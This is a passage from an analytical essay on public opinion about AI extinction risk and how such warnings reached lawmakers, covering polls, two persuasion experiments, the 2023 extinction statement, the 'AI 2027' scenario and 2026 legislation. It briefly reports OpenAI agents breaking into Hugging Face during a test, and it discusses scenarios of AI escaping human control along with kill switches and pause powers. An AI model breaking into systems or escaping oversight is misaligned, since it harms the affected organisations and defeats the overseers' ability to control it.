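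Many Russians share this fear. In a Russian poll of 1,800 adults in November 2026, 18% said fears of losing control of AI were definitely justified and 41% said they were more justified than not. Komsomolskaya Pravda reported the total as more than 60%, though its figures add up to 59%. The oldest Russians were the most worried, whereas in the AP-NORC poll Americans under 30 were more worried than those over 60.

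### General unease

Many people dislike AI for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Pew Research Center (2025) found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021. TechSpot's *Pew survey* gives a newer figure of 52%.

Another Pew report, published in April 2025, found that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. People who choose to work on AI are likely to be hopeful about it, so the gap doesn't prove that the public is badly informed. It is also weak evidence of what either group thinks about a singularity, since hopeful experts may expect an intelligence explosion and worried members of the public may never have heard of one.

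When people explain their worries themselves, they mostly describe ordinary problems. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), the main reasons Americans gave for calling AI unsafe were inaccurate information, malicious use and weak regulation. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. In another YouGov poll, about technology in general, 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy, but only 41% about a technology ending the human race.

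When a newspaper reports that "half of Americans are worried about AI" next to a story about superintelligence, readers may assume that superintelligence is what worries them. Most of those Americans may be thinking about fake videos or their jobs.

### Why rising worry doesn't show what the news did

In September 2026, 39% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* adds that 69% had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. These figures alone don't show that the news caused the rise.

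There may have been no real rise. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about the same size, chance alone could easily produce a three-point difference.

Even a larger rise would have several possible causes. Events such as the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic produce news, but they can also worry people directly, such as those who work in computer security. Editors also run more stories about whatever already worries their readers, so worry can cause coverage. If people who followed the news were more worried than the rest, that could be because worried people look for such stories.

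The same problem affects longer trends. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a repeated survey of American adults, found that people saw more threat from AI in 2023 than in 2021. ChatGPT came out in between and brought far more news about AI, but millions of people also tried it themselves. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March 2026 that 70% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. They may have read about layoffs or seen them at work.

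Poll results that stay the same are also hard to interpret. Quinnipiac found in September that 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March, even though the warnings about extinction came between the two polls. The warnings may have had no effect on this opinion, or good experiences with AI may have offset their effect.

Some apparent rises in public fear of AI come from changes to the questionnaire. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reported that AI had entered Americans' ten greatest fears for the first time. In the Chapman University survey behind the story, 51.9% feared that AI would harm the political process, making this the third most common fear. But this was the first edition of the survey to ask specifically about AI, so those fears could not have made the list earlier.

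### Five headlines about extinction

An experiment avoids these problems by randomly assigning what each person reads. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 paid online participants, mostly American and some British. One group read five headlines and opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading material would differ in subject but not in tone.

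Participants then rated several possible effects of AI. Hoes and Gilardi wanted to know whether the headlines about extinction would make people care less about present harms. The table shows the change in average ratings among people who read those headlines.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
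| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms if they occur | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines changed opinions slightly. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up one point while the others stayed where they were.

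A p-value is the chance of a result at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. They adjusted their p-values upwards because three or four would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance even if none of the hypotheses were true.

Only one result suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The third study, which was larger, found a slight rise instead. Hoes and Gilardi therefore report no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair reading. In all the groups, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more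 likely to do so.

The experiment's control group read nothing, so some of the effect could come from simply being reminded of AI. Reading five headlines once is also very different from months of coverage, whose effect might build up or might fade as readers stop noticing it. Each person took part once, so the results can't show whether the effect lasted until the next day.

### An evening at Harvard

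A longer, more personal kind of persuasion seems to have had a larger effect, though the evidence is weaker. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, then answered objections from the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and questions from the audience for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared people's views before and after.

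Both surveys asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming that companies continued largely unimpeded. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 could be matched across the two surveys, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| How much they had heard about the subject | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change |
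|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views the most, as expected of people hearing the arguments for the first time. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, so it could easily be due to chance.

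Kestin and Soares's abstract contains a more dramatic result, with the median rising from 50% to 70%. But each answer in that part of the scale covered a 20-point band, so a few people moving up were enough to shift the median by a whole band. Sixty-one percent of the group didn't change their answer.

The audience had chosen to attend an evening about a book with that title, and their average estimate was already about 50% before Soares spoke. In 2023, the median AI researcher gave 5% to a similar question that didn't assume companies would be unimpeded. Half the audience is also missing from the comparison, and if none of them changed their minds, the average change for the whole room would be about three points.

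The study also had no control group. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel they ought to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll, and this speaker also co-wrote the study. The second survey came right after the event, and Kestin and Soares report no later one.

Neither study tested how the date of a prediction or the person making it affects belief. To find out whether "by 2027" alarms people more than "by 2060", researchers would have to give randomly chosen readers the same article with different dates. They could test the effect of the speaker by attributing the same warning to the head of a lab, a professor or a critic of the industry. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so readers might dismiss a warning from the head of a lab, or they might find it more convincing because it seems to go against the company's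 interests.

### From worry to policy

People can believe that AI may destroy humanity and do very little about it. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% of Americans said that outcome was likely, but a few weeks later only about 0.6% of Americans named computers or technology as the country's most important problem.

The September 2026 polls show that belief in AI risk is only loosely connected to support for policies to address it. In Politico's poll, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk to humanity but 48% wanted to pause AI development, so at least 15% saw the risk and did not back a pause. In Quinnipiac's, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 13% wanted the standards without that concern.

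Support also depends on how strict the policy is. Quinnipiac found 47% in favour of slowing AI development and 30% in favour of stopping it until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for slowing AI separately from support for banning its most advanced forms. A survey of this kind can't show whether fear makes people support a ban or whether people who already favour strict regulation are more willing to report fear.

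Experiments could show whether coverage changes what the public believes, but the results so far are limited. In an audience at Harvard, the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, but they only had to agree with a statement. Hoes and Gilardi came closer to measuring behaviour by asking participants whether they would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development. The main text of their article focuses on concern and doesn't give the petition results.

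The campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern more effectively. However, people who express concern in a message test may not go on to join a campaign. The paper also predates the warnings of September 2026, when a slowdown became a mainstream political question.

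### Distraction or information?

Nature argued in a 2023 editorial that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and that people should discuss actual risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial to dispute it. Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the simplest form of Nature's complaint, which is that readers who worry about extinction will worry less about bias. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Gilardi said that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

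Their experiment didn't test a stronger form of the complaint, that attention to one issue takes reporters' time and research money away from another, even if readers can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes what people worry about from how institutions use their time and money. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can draw attention away from documented harms. To test that, researchers would have to count articles, grants or parliamentary hearings over time, and as with the polls, it would be hard to establish what caused any change.

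*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes one version of the argument, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and the hype distracts people from present harms. The first step may be wrong about the cause, because ChatGPT could have led to both the investment and the talk of extinction. The second step doesn't necessarily follow, since a company that attracts more money may also attract more scrutiny of what its products do now. These objections weaken the argument but don't rule out distraction.

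Defenders of such coverage say it informs people about a danger they would otherwise overlook. The Harvard newcomers became more worried and more confident in their answers, but their estimates moved further from the typical researcher's. They were better informed only if Soares is closer to the truth than most researchers are. A fairer test would use questions that already have answers. Researchers could ask readers of the September 2026 reports whether Chan and colleagues thought an intelligence explosion had begun. Readers who said yes would have learned something false.

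## How do such claims reach lawmakers and governments?

Officials hear about runaway AI from researchers and executives, who sign open letters, testify to committees and hold private briefings. They also read about it in forecasters' scenarios, in scientific reviews that governments commission, and in the press. Speeches and testimony leave a record of what officials heard, but a private briefing may leave little record beyond its date.

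The influence of such claims is easy to overstate. A link between a claim and a decision is documented if an official cited the claim as a reason for the decision. It is plausible if the official probably knew of the claim and then acted in line with it. If the only evidence is that the claim came before the decision, the link is just one of timing. Even a documented link doesn't prove that the claim influenced the decision, because politicians also cite experts to support decisions they have already made.

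### One sentence and a summit

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, wrote that the world's biggest creators of AI were "screaming in unison", although Meta's leaders had not signed. The statement gives no date and doesn't mention a singularity or an intelligence explosion, so people who disagreed about these could sign it.

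Eight days later, Britain announced that it would host the first major global summit on AI safety. The announcement, reprinted in SheCanCode's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned the experts' warning from the previous week. On 26 October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the statement in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He argued that leaders have a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers warn of such risks, and he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

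The link between the statement and British policy is therefore documented, but Sunak had already heard the idea. He had met the heads of the same three companies on 24 May and, according to their joint statement, quoted in The National (2023), they discussed risks up to and including "existential threats". Eight days is also very little time to plan an international summit, so the work probably began before the statement on extinction risk appeared. Private meetings had probably helped to start the policy, and the statement gave Sunak a public reason for it.

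Sunak called losing control to "super intelligence" an unlikely and extreme case, told people not to lose sleep over it, and declined to "rush to regulate". Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* still thought he paid too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to harms AI was already causing.

Sunak's proposal for an international panel of experts to report on the state of AI science, modelled on the one for climate change, had a lasting effect on how governments hear about an intelligence explosion. The International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition raised the possibility of a sharp acceleration, grew out of it. Bengio, who chairs the report, had signed the 2023 statement and later co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper. At least three of his co-authors on that paper, Hinton, Andrew Barto and Dawn Song, had also signed the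 statement. An official who reads the statement, the report and the paper is therefore hearing partly from the same people each time.

### The vice-president and the scenario

"AI 2027", published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and escape human control. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed its lead author, Kokotajlo, on his podcast in May. A few days later, Vice-President J. D. Vance mentioned in an interview with Douthat that he had read the paper.

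The remark shows that the scenario reached the second-highest official in the United States, but not that it changed any policy. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on if America stopped. In July 2025 the administration published an AI plan called "Winning the Race". Kokotajlo's scenario also contains a race with China, which ends badly in one of its two versions, so a reader could finish it wanting either to slow AI development or to speed it up. Vance may have held his view of China before he read it.

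The scenario's influence on people who write policy proposals is better documented. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments run war games to simulate an intelligence explosion, and cite an exercise based on "AI 2027" as one example. They also cite a later plan by the group behind "AI 2027" when discussing how to verify international agreements.

### September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* quotes him accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Well-known researchers backed him within days. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. By mid-September Altman and Amodei had agreed that AI development should slow down, according to ABC News' *AI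 rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Officials responded quickly. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, covered two senators' efforts to get a vote on their bill. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covered a more drastic proposal, and Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported it alongside the executives' appeal to the United Nations on the same day.

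| Date | What officials did | Known connection to the warnings | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September | Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal press for a vote on their AI bill | It came days after Coxon's resignation | Plausible |
| 23 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a permanent ban on superintelligence | Sanders later cited Hinton, Bengio and researchers who had left the labs | Documented |
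| 23 September | The UN Security Council hears from Altman and Amodei | The executives gave the warning in person | Documented as a briefing, with no known decision |
| 25 September | The United States announces an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents | The American name for the talks includes "super intelligence" | Timing only |
| 29 September | President Trump and six technology executives sign a voluntary accord | Altman and Amodei, who signed it, had called for a slowdown | Plausible |

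Hawley and Blumenthal had been interested in AI long before Coxon resigned. They led the Senate subcommittee that heard Altman testify on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement. The resignation may have helped them draw attention to a bill they already wanted.

Hinton also briefed members of Congress that autumn. Sanders later quoted Hinton's warning in the Senate, but Hinton has given the same warning in public since 2023, so the quotation doesn't show that the briefing persuaded anyone.

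The accord's name and the American name for the talks with China both contain the term "super intelligence", whereas Beijing called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. Officials in Washington had clearly adopted the vocabulary of the warnings, but the measures are more ordinary. According to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, the accord mostly calls for companies to have internal and external auditors assess safety, and Trump describes his approach as "self-policing". Two weeks before signing, he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. If he heard the warnings, they didn't persuade him that AI needs binding rules.

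Chan and colleagues' paper cannot explain the accord or the dialogue either, because it came out on 28 September, three days after the talks were announced and one day before the accord was signed. Some of its authors may have spoken to officials earlier, but nobody has documented that.

### After the midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November, and both leading labs soon asked for laws. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on 30 November Amodei urged Congress to require risk assessments and to let the government halt models too powerful to contain. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

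Amodei's most unusual request is aimed at the feedback loop. It would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest model to train its successor. If a training run takes three months and the wait is added to it, each generation would take five to six months, so a company could produce about two generations a year instead of four. The rule wouldn't limit how much each generation improves on the last.

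In a speech the same week, Sanders called AI a national emergency. According to UA.News' *US Senator Sanders calls AI an emergency*, which relays a TechCrunch report, he cited Hinton, Bengio and two former Google DeepMind researchers, as well as executives including Amodei, Altman and Musk. One of the two former DeepMind researchers was Turner, whose forecast of superintelligence had made headlines in November.

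Sanders's push for an AI bill is the clearest documented case of an American lawmaker using such warnings to argue for a law. The bill would make companies suspend advanced AI development until regulators had set safety requirements. The experts he cited don't all support it. Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in an essay, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. Sanders had proposed a moratorium on new data centres earlier in the year, so the warnings gave him new support for restrictions he already favoured.

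Sanders's bill would also make the confusion over terms a legal problem. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* says the bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or that could threaten humanity. Executives who broke the law could spend decades in prison, so a court might have to decide what counts as "most functions", which researchers haven't agreed on. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027.

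### Laws that follow incidents

Much of what Congress did on AI in 2026 had little to do with forecasts. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown.

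The breach may explain the bill's timing, though two days is little time to draft a bill from scratch. However, the bill might not have applied to the breach, because it covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing, and the break-in began during a test of an unreleased model. An intelligence explosion would raise the same problem, because labs use their best research systems internally first.

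Other pressures on lawmakers have even less to do with the singularity. WPXI's report on the Democrats' plans says that hearings about Nvidia, and the fear that its chips could end up in China, added to the sense of urgency in early December. In its March legislative framework, the White House asked Congress to deal with child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. Members are also arguing over whether federal rules should override state laws, a dispute that doesn't depend on predictions of an intelligence explosion. The Business Times attributes the better prospects for safety laws partly to the election results and partly to public concern about security and jobs.

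Lawmakers can investigate an incident by calling witnesses and reading logs, then write a rule to prevent a repeat. They can't do this with a forecast, which may be why British officials responded to one in 2023 with research and a summit instead of a law. But rules written after an incident tend to fit that incident, so they might not cover an intelligence explosion, which would be unlike anything before it.

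### What Chan and colleagues ask for

Chan and colleagues argue that governments should have plans ready for an intelligence explosion before there is anything to investigate, because progress during one would be faster than normal policymaking.

Their most immediate request is for companies to report standard figures to governments and outside auditors, including how much research AI does, how fast AI is improving, and the spending data that researchers need to estimate r, the return to research effort. Companies would also report how they supervise their internal systems and what has gone wrong with those systems. Governments could go further and place independent inspectors inside the companies, as American regulators do at nuclear power stations.

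The paper also calls for governments to be able to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion. A government could set safety conditions for further development or limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. It could also arrange with data centres to pause particular automated research jobs, and require companies to run some systems on networks with no outside connection. The paper proposes that countries share information about incidents, develop ways to verify agreements, and make clear how they would deter one another from racing ahead.

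Finally, society would need to adapt. The proposals include emergency plans for sudden job losses or a loss of control over AI, safeguards against governments abusing it, and better medical defences against engineered diseases.

The paper acknowledges that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing down every company except one it favours. It also doesn't specify what value of any indicator should prompt a government to intervene. This is a large gap, although nobody could set sensible thresholds without the data that the first request would produce.

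By December 2026, governments had adopted only small parts of this. The accord's outside auditors and the incident channel with China resemble two of the proposals, but the accord is voluntary, and work on both measures had begun before the paper appeared.

### Do the companies gain from the warnings?

Many people suspect that AI companies warn of an intelligence explosion because the warnings benefit them. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes one version of this suspicion, that the labs want a slowdown to escape the enormous cost of a race nobody can win. Another is that the warnings advertise how powerful the product is. A company might also welcome rules that its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

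Lawmakers can usefully ask who would pay for each measure. Giving the government power to halt Anthropic's models and putting inspectors in its offices would both cost Anthropic money. The kill switch bill would spare small rivals, since it covers only systems that cost over $100 million to train and, if offered to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. These measures are hard to explain as an attempt to hurt competitors.

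Other requests suit the companies better. Amodei supports tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, which would hold back Chinese rivals. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he also thinks governments may need to relax antitrust law so that labs can cooperate on safety. A compulsory wait for everyone might help whichever company is ahead, since its competitors couldn't use the time to overtake it with a new model. The voluntary accord burdened the signatories least, because nobody can enforce it.

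Anthropic also said on 30 November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after it went public. Investors may have been responding to the delay, but the shares were also recovering from a fall the week before, and rumours of an important result in encryption were circulating. One day's trading can't show which of these explains the rise, so it can't establish that the delay was good marketing.

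A related complaint is that talk of superintelligence crowds out better policy. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* supports standards and testing for powerful AI but argues that the "terrifying fantasy" of a takeover drowns out sober debate. It says AI that can help design a deadly virus can also help develop the vaccine. Chan and colleagues have a good answer to this example. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject it one person at a time, so faster design helps the attacker more.

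The complaint that alarming talk crowds out ordinary regulation is harder to judge. In 2026 Congress was considering audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection alongside the proposed ban, so the talk had not displaced ordinary regulation, though it had not led to much of it either.

### Is an explosion the wrong thing to plan for?

In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), the economist Noah Smith accepts that an intelligence explosion is possible but argues that it is the wrong focus for safety policy, because slowing AI down wouldn't prevent one. If an explosion begins when AI reaches a certain level, halving the pace of progress would move it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and Smith agrees with Vinge that competition between countries rules that out. He also argues that safety research couldn't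 keep up once the explosion began, since by then superhuman AI would be doing the research.

A delay of two to five years would matter more than Smith allows. The British government held a summit only five months after the extinction statement, and announced a new institute in between. Chan and colleagues say that legal and physical safeguards can take years to build, so a delay of that length could determine whether they exist in time. Amodei says a slowdown is worthwhile only if companies use it, for instance to improve monitoring and testing. He proposes checkpoints that require a model reaching a certain level of capability to meet specific safety standards before it goes further.

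Smith also treats slowing down as something that happens only before the intelligence explosion. But a compulsory wait between generations of AI, or a power to pause particular jobs in a data centre, would still apply after AI had taken over the research, and would slow the feedback loop itself. These rules would work only if every leading company and country obeyed them, and Amodei himself warns that authoritarian governments might cheat in secret. Smith's doubts about a global halt therefore also apply to a global speed limit, though a limit would require less of each country.

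Smith's other argument is stronger. Nobody calls AI's recent leap in mathematics an explosion, yet if AI keeps improving at the same steady pace, he still expects it to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years. He adds that businesses often adopt a technology suddenly once it becomes good enough, as they did with electricity, so even smooth progress in AI could bring abrupt economic change. A government that prepared only for an explosion could be unprepared for these changes.

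Most of Chan and colleagues' proposals, such as outside audits, emergency plans and medical defences, would be useful whatever the value of r. The main exception is detailed reporting on how much AI research AI systems are doing, which few officials would think to ask for unless they took an intelligence explosion seriously. Such reporting is less burdensome than a ban or a pause, and it may give governments their earliest warning if Smith is wrong, though they won't have needed the statistics if he is right.

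Smith also told the podcaster Liron Shapira that Shapira's and Yudkowsky's record of getting safety policy adopted was "nil", because they talk to Washington as if it were an internet forum (Shapira, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*). That would be too harsh a verdict on everyone who warns about AI, since Sunak quoted the 2023 statement when he announced his institute. But Sunak had already met the heads of the labs, and Congress acted fastest after a break-in.
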